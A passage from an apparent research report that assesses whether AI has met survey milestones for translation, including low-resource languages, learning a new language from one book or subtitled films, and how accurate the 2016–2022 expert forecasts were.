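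The last row is partly circular, because choosing languages by how much text they have excludes those with little. Only eight of those 30 had a direct comparison in 2025. But the survey's examples fit this ranking better than a ranking by speakers. Czech ranks about 15th by share of websites but has far fewer than 50 million speakers, a threshold that 38 languages meet. Whoever chose it as an example of a popular language was probably thinking of languages that people often translate by computer.

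Translation can be good even in languages where the evidence is weak. Bhojpuri, an Indian language with 53 million speakers, also has a negligible share of websites, yet Gemini outscored the agency in it in 2025. *North Small Translate* calls WMT24++, a test covering 55 languages and dialects, mostly solved. But automatic metrics track human ratings less well in low-resource languages, so this is only modest evidence of good translation in the languages at the bottom of the table.

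The translation date of 2025 therefore holds if "most popular languages" means more than half of the popular languages. It is less certain if the phrase means all of the top ten, because those include Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and WMT didn't compare machine translation with an agency's work in any of the three that year.

### How systems learn from very little text

A system can learn a language partly from related languages, which researchers call transfer. "Nabila zásobník", the Czech for "She loaded the magazine", is also correct Slovak, so a system trained on Czech can translate that Slovak sentence without having seen any Slovak.

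Transfer to languages that a system doesn't officially support can work surprisingly well. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) tested an older Meta system on Bible passages in 1,560 languages, only about 150 of which it officially supported. They estimated that its English translations were passable for 221 languages, so at least 70 of those must have lacked official support.

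Developers can also search the web for sentences that happen to be translations of each other, which they call mining. They train an encoder to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in any language. To compare an English sentence with vector $u$ and a Hausa sentence with vector $v$, they compute

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The best-matching pairs become training data.

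Mined sentence pairs are often messy. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) used a largely mined collection of about a million sentence pairs in English and Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. After they removed duplicates and pairs with very different lengths, only 12% remained.

A third method is back-translation, which the Prague team used to turn ordinary Czech text into training pairs. Meta's latest system used about 135 million back-translated sentences in over 2,000 languages, and only about 100,000 mined sentences in 60 languages.

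Back-translation needs a system that can already translate the language a little, so it has to start from some human translation. For many languages that is the Bible, which exists in more than 2,000 languages and has numbered verses that are easy to match up. Its narrow vocabulary and often archaic style are a problem for translating text messages.

Speech recognisers can learn from recordings without transcripts. In self-supervised training, developers hide short stretches of a recording and train an encoder to identify the missing sound from what comes before and after. The encoder learns which sounds matter in speech and how they fit together, so it needs far fewer transcribed recordings later. Google trained its Universal Speech Model this way on 12 million hours of speech in over 300 languages.

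Finally, a user can put examples in the prompt. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes a system that does this for languages such as Khasi and Bodo. The system searches a collection of existing translations for sentences that share words with the new one, giving more weight to rare words, and puts the best matches into a prompt for Gemini. The developers don't have to train anything, and they can add a language by adding translations to the collection.

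### From 200 languages to 1,600

In 2022 Meta's No Language Left Behind project released a system that translated between about 200 languages. Researchers had worried that each added language would make a system worse at the others, because all the languages share the same parameters. The project kept translation quality fairly high by collecting much more data and changing the network's design. It also produced a test set, FLORES-200, which other researchers adopted as the standard for low-resource languages.

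Meta then extended speech recognition to more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had covered (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025, *Omnilingual ASR*). Its recogniser combines a self-supervised encoder of up to 7 billion parameters with a decoder modelled on those in large language models. Local organisations paid native speakers to record themselves, producing an average of 10 hours of transcribed speech in each of over 300 languages.

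One version can transcribe a language it wasn't trained on if a speaker supplies a few recordings with transcripts. Keren and colleagues say the results are reasonable but not as good as in languages it was trained on. The feature could be very useful to people whose language has no speech recognition, but it doesn't affect the transcription milestone, which systems have already met in English.

In 2026 Meta's Omnilingual MT did the same for translation. Alastruey and colleagues estimated how many of the 1,560 Bible languages each system could translate into English at two levels of quality. "Passable" corresponds to a human rating of 2.5 and roughly means that the translation usually conveys a sentence's core meaning. "Good" corresponds to a rating of 3.5.

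| System | Passable | Share of 1,560 | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (2022) | 221 | 14% | About 130 |
| Omnilingual MT, encoder and decoder | 416 | 27% | About 130 |
| Omnilingual MT, language model | 440 | 28% | About 130 |

The number of languages with passable results has nearly doubled since 2022, but the number with good results has hardly changed. About 8% of the languages reach the higher standard with any of the three systems.

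Even these figures may overstate translation quality. The team scored the Bible translations with an automatic metric rather than having people rate them, then converted the scores into estimated human ratings using a curve fitted to different texts. The English Bible is also in the training data of practically every language model, so a system that recognises a few words of a famous verse might produce the rest from memory, which it couldn't do with text it hadn't seen in training.

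However, Meta compared its models only with other models that anyone can download. Meta's largest model has 8 billion parameters. The best commercial models are much stronger at translating between languages with plenty of data, and they may also be stronger for languages with little data.

### Reading a language is easier than writing it

The Czech for "she waited" is "čekala" and the Slovak is "čakala". A system trained only on Czech can easily infer what the Slovak word means, but to write Slovak correctly, it must have learned that this vowel changes. For the same reason, systems generally do better when translating out of a low-resource language than into one.

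Alastruey and colleagues had people rate translations in 57 directions to compare their own model with whichever rival did best on automatic tests. They counted a language as low-resource if they had fewer than a million translated sentence pairs for it.

| Direction | Language pairs | Rival's average | Omnilingual MT's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between well-resourced languages | 16 | 3.45 | 4.03 |
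| From low-resource to well-resourced | 15 | 2.69 | 3.26 |
| From well-resourced to low-resource | 18 | 1.61 | 2.99 |
| Between low-resource languages | 8 | 2.66 | 2.96 |

On this scale, a translation that leaves out or mistranslates crucial information scores 2. The rivals averaged below 2 when translating into low-resource languages, so a large share of their output must have been useless. Omnilingual MT did far better and passed the 2.5 threshold, but still scored about a point lower than when translating between well-resourced languages. The groups contain different languages, so small differences between the rows mean little.

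*LingBench++* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, often returned no text for the languages with the least data, such as Tamasheq, Nuer and Kabiyè.

The survey's wording doesn't mention direction, but a fluent bilingual can translate either way, and a machine that only translates out of Hausa would do half of what that person can do. Requiring both directions makes the milestone harder to meet in any low-resource language that counts as popular, because the usual tests of understanding cover only the easier direction, out of the language.

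### Why parity is hard to show

To show that a machine has matched a person, researchers need good human translations, qualified raters and reliable metrics. All three are scarce for low-resource languages.

Taguchi and colleagues checked the human translations in FLORES+, the current version of the NLLB test set. Professionals had translated its English sentences, other professionals had reviewed the translations, and the set's creators claimed a quality score of over 90%. For each of four languages, a native speaker checked 50 sentences and classed each error as minor, major or critical. A critical error makes the sentence unfit for use.

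The original definition of the quality score wasn't detailed enough to reproduce, so Taguchi and colleagues made their own. A correct sentence gets 3 points, one with minor errors 2, one with major errors 1 and one with critical errors 0. The score is the share of the maximum points:

$$\mathrm{TQS} = \frac{3C + 2E_{\text{minor}} + E_{\text{major}}}{3 \times 50}$$

where $C$ is the number of correct sentences and each $E$ is the number of sentences with errors of that severity.

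| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% |

Only one of the 50 Jinghpaw sentences was correct. In another, the English is about police telling protesters to move back onto the pavement because of the traffic, but the Jinghpaw is about police asking people to tidy up the houses that are blocking the road.

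The comparison with the claimed 90% is rough because the scores are defined differently. When Taguchi and colleagues instead counted errors per word, Asante Twi scored 94% and the other three were still below 90%. Each language also had only one rater, and another speaker might have been more lenient, though it's hard to imagine one lenient enough to bring the Jinghpaw set up to 90%.

A faulty test set can make a better system look worse. Taguchi and colleagues trained a small NLLB model further on Jinghpaw folktales, dictionary examples and filtered web data. They measured its English translations with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human one. The model's score rose from 2.3 to 12.9 on folktales and from 17.4 to 23.4 on everyday dialogues, but fell from 12.8 to 6.9 on FLORES+, the faulty test set. The folktale score rose partly because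 the training data included similar stories, but the dialogues came from a textbook the model hadn't seen.

Beating a bad human translation also proves very little, which is why the Maasai result from 2025 doesn't count for much.

Many of the English sentences suit these languages poorly. The Jinghpaw rater knew of no accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, or for spring as a season, since Kachin State doesn't have four seasons. A fluent bilingual with no training might do badly on such sentences too. A fair test of the survey's standard would use texts that people in Kachin State write and read.

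It's also hard to find people to translate and to rate translations. Alastruey and colleagues write that in many of these communities, older people speak the local language and the country's official language, while younger people who have moved to the cities speak better English but are less fluent in the local language. Few people may be fluent in both English and the local language. Meta therefore asked some translators to work from another major language, such as Spanish for K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala. This gives better translations, but it doesn't provide an English–K'iche' bilingual whose translations can be compared with a machine's.

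Automatic metrics are least reliable for languages with little data, where researchers need them most. Alastruey and colleagues measured how closely the metrics' rankings of translations matched people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best metric scored 0.62 for translation between languages with at least 50 million translated sentence pairs, but only 0.47 for translation from one of those languages into one with less data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) sets out to check the metrics against human judgment in two African languages, one of which, Hausa, has 94 million speakers.

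Alastruey and colleagues multiplied each metric score by a language detector's confidence that the translation was in the right language, so that metrics would not reward text in the wrong one. If a metric gives 0.9 to a fluent Russian translation that should have been in Kazakh, and the detector gives a 2% chance that it is Kazakh, the adjusted score is 0.018. This removes the obvious failures, but the team still had no metric that could judge whether a translation into a low-resource language was grammatical or natural.

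The detector also can't determine what counts as correct when a language has no single standard. The South Azerbaijani rater flagged 29 of the 50 sentences for spelling, and often complained about an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Some writers leave this character out, and an untrained bilingual might also do so. Dialects cause a similar problem. Metrics matched human ratings especially badly for English to Egyptian Arabic because the raters penalised translations into Modern Standard Arabic and the metrics didn't.

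### What speakers think

Surveys of speakers could fill some of these gaps, but few good ones exist. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) reports how freelance writers scored AI's performance in their own language, relative to a score of 10 for English.

| Language | Average score | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| French | 8.5 | 24 |
| Spanish | 8.3 | 11 |
| German | 8.0 | 25 |
| Hausa | 8.0 | 1 |
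| Arabic | 7.6 | 16 |
| Swahili | 7.3 | 8 |
| Bengali | 7.0 | 2 |
| Hindi | 7.0 | 1 |
| Chinese | 6.0 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 4.0 | 1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 2.0 | 1 |

Of the languages with weak evidence in the earlier table, only Swahili was scored by more than two people. It scored only slightly below Arabic, but its eight respondents disagreed a lot. Scores from single respondents are nearly worthless as averages, since they place Hausa two points above Chinese. The writers were also judging AI in general rather than translation.

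*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compares how often people used each language with a chatbot and how well AI models score on a general knowledge test in that language. Languages in which the models scored below about 65 were rarely used, generally less than a hundredth as often as English. Above that score, use rose with the score. African languages were almost entirely absent.

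This pattern fits the idea that people stop using a language with a model that handles it badly. But educated people in Nigeria or Kenya often write in English at work anyway, and early chatbot users are more likely than most people to be comfortable in English. Speakers may therefore think better of the models than the pattern suggests.

Hult (2025) warns in the *Fortune* article "The world's best AI models operate in English" that even Cantonese, with over 80 million speakers, risks falling further behind.

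### Three positions on the gap

The survey asked only about popular languages, which excludes the great majority of the world's 7,000 languages, such as Jinghpaw and Maasai. But Swahili and Hausa each have more speakers than Korean, so they qualify as popular if we rank languages by number of speakers. Even if we include them, the milestone still counts as met because it allows exceptions.

Others argue that because of the gap, machines can't be said to translate as well as people. *AI's Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers* says that AI produces fluent results in only a tiny minority of the world's languages, and Meta's figures support that. In *The False Hope Of AI For Warzone Language Needs*, Rahimi (2026) warns the British and American militaries against relying on AI translation, partly because it handles low-resource languages poorly. An army can't choose which language the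 people around it speak, so a system that works in 30 languages may be no help.

These are good reasons to reject the claim that machines have matched people at translation in general. They don't refute the survey's narrower claim, which compares a machine with an untrained bilingual in popular languages. Rahimi is mainly concerned with intelligence work and other high-stakes operations, and an untrained bilingual wouldn't be good enough for those either.

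The third view is that the gap is real but closing. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* roughly agrees, describing the tools as rapidly improving but with significant gaps in low-resource languages. This view fits the evidence best, although the gap is closing unevenly. Meta's newer systems moved about 200 languages from unusable to passable but did not noticeably increase the number that are good. Moving from passable to good probably requires much more text, since Alastruey and colleagues found a clear improvement in languages with more than a million translated sentence pairs. Many of the widely spoken languages with weak evidence have tens of millions of speakers who could produce that text, but a language with a few thousand speakers may never have it.

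## Can a machine learn to translate a new language from a single document or from subtitled films?

Methods for low-resource languages mostly depend on thousands of translated sentences or on a related language with plenty of text. Two more of the surveys' milestones require a machine to translate a language that is entirely new to it. In one, it learns from a single document and its translation, like the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Greek and Egyptian. In the other, it learns only from subtitled films.

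### What the surveys asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes a Rosetta Stone milestone in which a machine gets one document in both English and a newly discovered language. It must then translate a different text from that language into English "as well as a team of human experts". Respondents had to assume that the language is difficult and that every word of the text to be translated appears in the document.

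The subtitles milestone requires a machine to "translate speech in a new language" after learning from "only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language", though it can also use ordinary training data for other languages.

| Milestone | Respondents in 2016 | 2016 aggregate | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone | 35 | About 2033 (16.6 years) | 2036 | 2032 |
| Subtitles | 38 | 2026 (10 years) | 2026 | 2028 |

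The medians come from Alexander, who judged in 2023 that machines had met neither milestone. The Rosetta Stone date is one of five out of 32 that moved earlier between the two surveys.

The Rosetta Stone milestone is easier than it sounds, because the machine only has to translate into English and match the experts. With one document to work from, the experts might produce a poor translation too. But the survey doesn't specify how long the document is or how much time they have, so whether a machine succeeds could depend on whether the experts get a week or ten years.

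### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Machine Translation from One Book, which Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known experiment of this kind. Language models had to translate Kalamang, a Papuan language that linguists had only recently documented and that the models hadn't learned. They worked from a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. A linguist did the same task for comparison.

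The experiment used a score called chrF, which measures how many sequences of one to six letters a translation shares with a correct one. If the correct English is "She was cold" and the machine writes "She was gold", the two share 90% of their single letters, 78% of their pairs and 20% of their six-letter sequences, ignoring spaces. The average across all six lengths is 54 out of 100, even though the machine's sentence makes no sense.

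Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* that the best original model scored 45.8 when translating from English to Kalamang, and the linguist scored 57.0. In 2024 Google fitted the whole book into the prompt of a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 59.1. Shaw and colleagues then got 58.2 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without any materials, GPT-4.1 scored only 17.4, so it can't have learned much Kalamang in training.

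The machines' lead over the linguist is too small to mean much, because GPT-4.1's score has a standard error of about 3 points. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, add that the test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and that the linguist may have learned from them during the test.

The experiment meets two of the milestone's conditions, because the language was new to the models and a human expert attempted the same task. But the milestone requires a comparison with a team of experts, and the experiment used only one linguist. The models also had a grammar book, which gives much more help than a bilingual text because its author had already worked out how the language functions and explained it in English.

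### Did the grammar help?

If the models relied on the explanations, we would learn little from their success about translating from a bilingual document. Aycock and colleagues therefore separated the book's translated examples, about 18% of its text, from the rest. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, and scored the results with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

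| Material in the prompt | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Explanations only | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Translated examples only | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English, the direction the milestone requires. The whole book worked better for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to its extra vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the score rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. This is encouraging for the milestone because its document must contain every word.

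Other experiments mostly gave similar results. Shaw and colleagues describe a study of 16 languages in which a model did better, with three exceptions, when given a dictionary and translated sentences than when given the full grammar book. For some of those languages, *Speaking of Language* (2026) calls the English translations "almost usable". In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) compressed the whole Kalamang book into a small memory for an 8-billion-parameter model. With this memory, the model translated no better than it did with a selected part of the book.

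Researchers can also train a model in the general skill of using such materials. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, had a small model write several translations of each sentence, scored them with chrF, and made the better ones more likely. They then tested it on five languages it hadn't trained on. Its average score translating into those languages rose from 18 before training to 27 afterwards. A model trained to copy correct translations fell to 9, apparently because it had memorised the training languages instead of learning to use the prompt.

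They also trained versions without some of the materials. From Kalamang to English, leaving out the grammar passages lowered the score only from 38.4 to 38.2. Leaving out the dictionary instead lowered it to 31.5, and leaving out the translated sentences lowered it to 29.3. The dictionary is therefore a bigger departure from the milestone than the grammar. A machine given only a bilingual document has to work out which word means what.

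### A linguist and a machine with the same books

Shaw and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison on Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak, mainly in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. They had GPT-4.1 translate English sentences into Kanuri using a dictionary and either a whole grammar book or only the 2,001 translated sentences in it. A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri translated 102 of the same English sentences using the same dictionary and grammar book.

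Kanuri speakers then translated the results back into English, and an English speaker judged whether the machine's version or one that had come through a native speaker was closer to the original. On the table's scale, 100 would mean as good as a native speaker.

| Translator | Accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with translated sentences | 29 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 with the whole grammar | 21 | 9 |
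| Linguist | 27 | 12 |

GPT-4.1 and the linguist translated about equally well, and both did badly. The Rosetta Stone milestone compares the machine with experts who have the same document, so the result still counts in the machine's favour. But the test was of translation into Kanuri rather than into English, and both had a dictionary. GPT-4.1 may also have seen some Kanuri before, since Google Translate has supported the language since 2024.

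### Puzzles with no dictionary

Linguistics competitions for school students include problems that organisers call Rosetta Stone puzzles. In one about Gilbertese, a language of Kiribati, "Ko nakonako ŋkoe" means "You are walking" and "I takaakaro ŋai" means "I am playing". A solver can work out that "Ko takaakaro ŋkoe" means "You are playing".

In *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026), Majmudar, Huang and colleagues gave 16 of these puzzles to two language models and two students with experience in such competitions. On average, the students got 92% of the answers right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84% and GPT-5 78%. Ordinary contestants had averaged 49%.

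These puzzles are closer to the milestone than a grammar book is, since the solver has only a short bilingual text and perhaps a sentence of background. They are also much smaller. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) analyses 53 such puzzles and finds an average of 16 examples in each. Puzzle writers also make sure that every puzzle has a solution, which nobody can guarantee for a real document. The experienced solvers' lead is evidence that machines hadn't reached expert level when Majmudar and colleagues tested them in October 2025, but both models are now more than a year old.

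### Languages that no model has seen

Any real language with enough material for a test may also be in a model's training data. *Rashid* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by disguising ten well-known languages, including Czech, with a cipher that consistently replaces each letter with another. The cipher preserves the grammar. If "Nabila" becomes "Tokuro", for example, the final -o shows that the subject is a woman, as the -a did.

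For each passage, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 three translated examples, dictionary entries and grammar notes. An automatic judge gave 88% of the model's English translations the worst possible score, and the researchers found the output unusable. A nearly complete dictionary improved the translations, but they were still far worse than those from the undisguised languages.

This is some evidence against the milestone, because the languages were new to the model and the texts were realistic. But three examples are far less than a whole bilingual document, and the main dictionary lacked many of the words. No human experts attempted the task, and with so little material they might also have produced something unusable.

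### Lost scripts

The language of an ancient script can be new to everyone. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019) describes a program that had no bilingual text. Its test case was Linear B, a Bronze Age script that scholars had already deciphered as an early form of Greek. The program looked for consistent matches between the script's signs and Greek letters, and it found the right Greek equivalent for 67.3% of the Linear B words that have one.

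The program worked without a translation, which is harder than the milestone requires, but it relied on a known related language and matched individual words instead of translating a text. *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (2020) extends the approach to scripts that don't consistently mark where words end. It also notes that human experts had made every known decipherment of a lost language up to then.

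In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he had used Anthropic's Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions in the Indus script, which is about 4,000 years old. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), Tamil fits the inscriptions better than Sanskrit or Munda under Raj's method. But when the information architect Harsha Garlapati ran Japanese through the same code, it produced a Japanese reading of a seal, so the method's results aren't good evidence that the inscriptions are in Tamil. The inscriptions are typically about five signs long, and there is no bilingual text to check a reading against.

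A cipher is much easier to check. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that GPT-6 Astra broke a French military code in six hours, starting from one prompt and one image. A wrong key would almost certainly have produced gibberish. The hidden text was in a known language, so this wasn't translation from a new one. But the result raises a problem for repeating Bafna and colleagues' experiment. They confirmed that the models of the time couldn't undo their cipher, but a model as good at codebreaking as GPT-6 Astra might simply turn "Tokuro" back into Czech.

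### Subtitled films

The subtitles milestone refers to "films with subtitles in the new language", but it is unclear which language the actors speak and which the subtitles are in.

| Actors speak | Subtitles are in | What the machine must work out |
|---|---|---|
| The new language | English | Which sounds match which English words |
| The new language | The new language | What any of it means |
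| English | The new language | How the new language sounds |

If the subtitles are in English, every line of dialogue comes with a translation, and the task is close to what labs already do. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper partly on foreign speech paired with English text, so that it could translate speech directly. This does not meet the milestone, because the training data also included transcripts in many of the languages, and none of the languages was new in the survey's sense.

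If the actors and subtitles both use the new language, the films give the machine ideal training data for transcription but no translations. It would have to learn meanings from the pictures, or by matching the language to ones it knows, as the Linear B program did. With unlimited films this may well be possible, especially for a language with close relatives, but there is much less evidence for it.

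The wording also sets no standard of quality, such as matching human performance, so a rough translation that conveys the gist of a conversation might be enough.

### Was either feasible by late 2026?

None of these experiments is either of the tests that the surveys describe, and both would be awkward to run. Marking a translation requires someone who can read the language, but if people can read it, the machine may have trained on it. This is a particular problem for the subtitles milestone, because a language with a huge supply of subtitled films also has plenty of text online. To rule out earlier training, a lab would have to train a large model from scratch on data with every trace of the language removed, which is expensive and has little commercial value.

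The Rosetta Stone milestone was more likely than not feasible by late 2026. Machines had matched a lone linguist on Kalamang by 2024 and on Kanuri by 2025, although both times they had a dictionary. They trailed experienced puzzle solvers in 2025, but one of the richest labs could give a far stronger model the kind of training Šnajdr and colleagues used. The main reason for doubt is that a team of expert linguists who check each other's work over many months might do much better than the individuals in these experiments. A difficult language would give the team more chances to pull ahead.

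The subtitles milestone was probably feasible too if the subtitles are in English and the translation only has to be serviceable, but it is unclear whether it was feasible with subtitles in the new language. Neither milestone has a date on which its full wording was met, and any date before 2026 would be a guess about what a lab could have done.

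## How accurate were the forecasts?

We can measure how far off the translation and transcription forecasts were because we have dates when those milestones were met as fully worded. We don't have such dates for the Rosetta Stone and subtitles milestones. Reading aloud doesn't have one yet either, but the dates by which researchers in 2016 gave it a 50% chance have arrived, so we can score that forecast too.

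### How earlier graders ruled

Zhang and colleagues counted only two milestones that somebody had publicly achieved by January 2022: winning at poker and at Atari games. They thought reading aloud might already be feasible, but knew of nobody who had tested a recent system against the survey's description. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be achieved by then, with a 95% range of one to seven, so chance could explain the shortfall.

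In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* (2023), Levermore, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 of the survey's milestones. As of February 2023, he counted transcription as met, but translation and reading aloud as unmet.

He argued that Whisper probably transcribed better than a typical person, because it came close to professional transcribers in OpenAI's own comparison. This was a good inference, and later experiments with noisy speech supported it, but at the time nobody had published a test of Whisper against ordinary listeners in noise.

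Levermore had less evidence for translation. He asked three bilingual friends, only one of whom had studied translation, and all three thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. He also noted that *Le Monde* has native English speakers edit the machine-assisted translations in its English edition, and that one organisation he knew still paid untrained bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese. The friends were the right kind of people to ask, but they were judging their own work, and nobody compared their translations with a machine's. A newspaper also needs better English than an untrained bilingual can usually write. Levermore called his friends' evidence "questionable anecdata" and acknowledged that businesses might just be slow to change.

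Scott Alexander, commenting on the post, had planned to disagree with Levermore on both. He was going to count translation as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, and transcription as unmet because he remembered the question as requiring a machine to match the best human transcribers. When Levermore pointed out that the wording was "a typical human", Alexander accepted all of Levermore's verdicts, though he was least sure about translation.

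Another reader tried Whisper on a noisy recording of accented speech and thought it did slightly worse than a typical person would. He also said that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than he did, except for idioms. But he is one untrained bilingual, and Levermore's friends thought they translated better than the machine.

Alexander then published his own grading, which is inconsistent about transcription. His first table, which covers the 2016 forecasts, dates the milestone to 2022, but his next two list it as unmet. This is more than a misprint in one row, because he also omits transcription from the nine milestones he says came earlier than the 2022 panel expected. Including it would have strengthened his case against that panel. All three tables list translation and reading aloud as unmet, as Levermore did.

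Nobody seems to have published a newer grading of these three milestones. The 2023 verdicts are compatible with the dates in this report, because the plausible range starts in 2022 for transcription and in 2023 for translation.

### Errors in years

The table compares each 50% date with the narrow-test and full-wording dates. A plus sign means the forecast was too late, and a minus sign means it was too early. For reading aloud, the table uses 2027 as the earliest possible full-wording date.

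| Forecast | 50% date | Narrow-test date | Error | Full-wording date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 2016 aggregate | 2024 | 2018 | +6 | 2025 | −1 |
| Translation, 2016 median | 2023 | 2018 | +5 | 2025 | −2 |
| Translation, 2019 median | 2024 | 2018 | +6 | 2025 | −1 |
| Translation, 2022 median | 2027 | 2018 | +9 | 2025 | +2 |
| Transcription, 2016 aggregate | 2024 | 2016 | +8 | 2024 | 0 |
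| Transcription, 2016 median | 2026 | 2016 | +10 | 2024 | +2 |
| Transcription, 2019 median | 2024 | 2016 | +8 | 2024 | 0 |
| Transcription, 2022 median | 2027 | 2016 | +11 | 2024 | +3 |
| Reading aloud, 2016 aggregate | 2025 | 2024 | +1 | None yet | −2 or worse |
| Reading aloud, 2016 median | 2026 | 2024 | +2 | None yet | −1 or worse |
| Reading aloud, 2019 median | 2022 | 2024 | −2 | None yet | −5 or worse |
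| Reading aloud, 2022 median | 2027 | 2024 | +3 | None yet | Open |

The 2023 aggregate forecasts for all three tasks were 2028 or earlier. They were therefore at most three years too late for translation and four years too late for transcription, judged by the full wording, but we can't be more precise without exact dates.

Judged by the full wording of the milestones, the 2016 aggregate forecast was within a year on both translation and transcription, eight years ahead. The 2022 panel was off by two or three years, even though the milestones were only two or three years away. Transcription may already have been feasible while the panel was filling in the survey, because Whisper came out a few weeks after it closed.

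The full-wording errors are the fairer measure of the translation and transcription forecasts. These forecasts look very inaccurate when judged by the narrow-test dates, but those dates ignore most of the conditions in the questions.

Under the feasibility clause, a task can count as feasible up to a year before a lab achieves it, which makes the AI Impacts forecasts look up to a year later relative to events. If translation became feasible in 2024, the 2016 aggregate forecast was exactly right, and if transcription became feasible in 2023, its transcription forecast was one year too late. The 2016 median forecast of 2026 for reading aloud could also still be right, because the task may have been feasible that year if a top lab fools expert listeners in the first half of 2027.

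The 2019 respondents did about as well as the 2016 aggregate on translation and transcription, though they were forecasting three years later. They were much too optimistic about reading aloud. Their median forecast was that somebody would publicly match a voice actor within three years, by autumn 2022. They may have been impressed by the neural voices of the time, which already sounded good in short clips.

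### Scoring the probabilities

Errors in years treat a forecast as a single date, but the respondents gave probabilities. Somebody who says there is a 10% chance of rain isn't wrong just because it rains. The Brier score handles this by taking the gap between the probability and what happened, squaring it, and averaging over all the forecasts:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

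Here $p_i$ is the probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

To score the forecasts, we need the probability the panel gave to each milestone by a particular date. Levermore counted a milestone as feasible on a given date if somebody publicly achieved it within the following year. In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, he could therefore judge forecasts for the first five and a half years.

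The median respondent who gave dates put translation at 10% after three years and 50% after seven. Levermore rounded down to the last probability that had come due, which was 10%. Transcription and reading aloud were both at 10% after five years and 50% after ten, so they also count as 10%. With transcription met and the other two unmet, the score is

$$\frac{(0.1-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 + (0.1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01}{3} \approx 0.28$$

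This score is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. If transcription was unmet, as in Alexander's later tables, the score is 0.01, which is nearly perfect. If transcription and translation were both met, it is 0.54, which is very poor. The forecasts are the same in all three cases, so how accurate the panel looks depends on the grader's verdicts.

Rounding down is also unfair to the panel, as Levermore acknowledged. Someone who gives translation a 50% chance within seven years presumably doesn't think it has only a 10% chance within five and a half. A simple alternative is to draw a straight line between the two points. Translation then gets

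$$10\% + 40\% \times \frac{5.5 - 3}{7 - 3} = 35\%$$

and the other two get 14%.

December 2026 is ten and a half years after the survey, so we can score the first nine and a half years. Rounding down gives 50% for translation and 10% for both transcription and speech synthesis. Linear interpolation gives 62.5% for translation and 46% for the other two. The table shows the scores under different verdicts.

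| Date | Milestones counted as met | Rounding down | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Transcription | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| February 2023 | None | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| February 2023 | Transcription and translation | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| December 2026 | All three | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| December 2026 | Transcription and translation | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| December 2026 | Translation | 0.09 | 0.19 |

In this report's judgment, machines have met the milestones for translation and transcription but not for reading aloud. These verdicts give 0.36 with rounding down and 0.21 with straight lines.

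The big difference between the two methods comes mostly from when the forecasts are scored. The panel gave transcription 50% at ten years, but rounding down from nine and a half years gives 10%. By mid-2027 the horizon will be ten years, all three milestones will count as 50%, and the score will be exactly 0.25 whichever of them machines have met. The straight-line score is more sensible, but we can't learn much from it either, because every probability is near 50% and the possible scores run only from 0.19 to 0.32.

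The half of the panel who gave probabilities are easier to score, since they stated a chance for ten years after the survey and that date passed in mid-2026. Levermore couldn't use their answers in 2023 because none had come due. Their medians were 50% for translation, 65% for transcription and 50% for reading aloud, which gives

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.1225 + 0.25}{3} \approx 0.21$$

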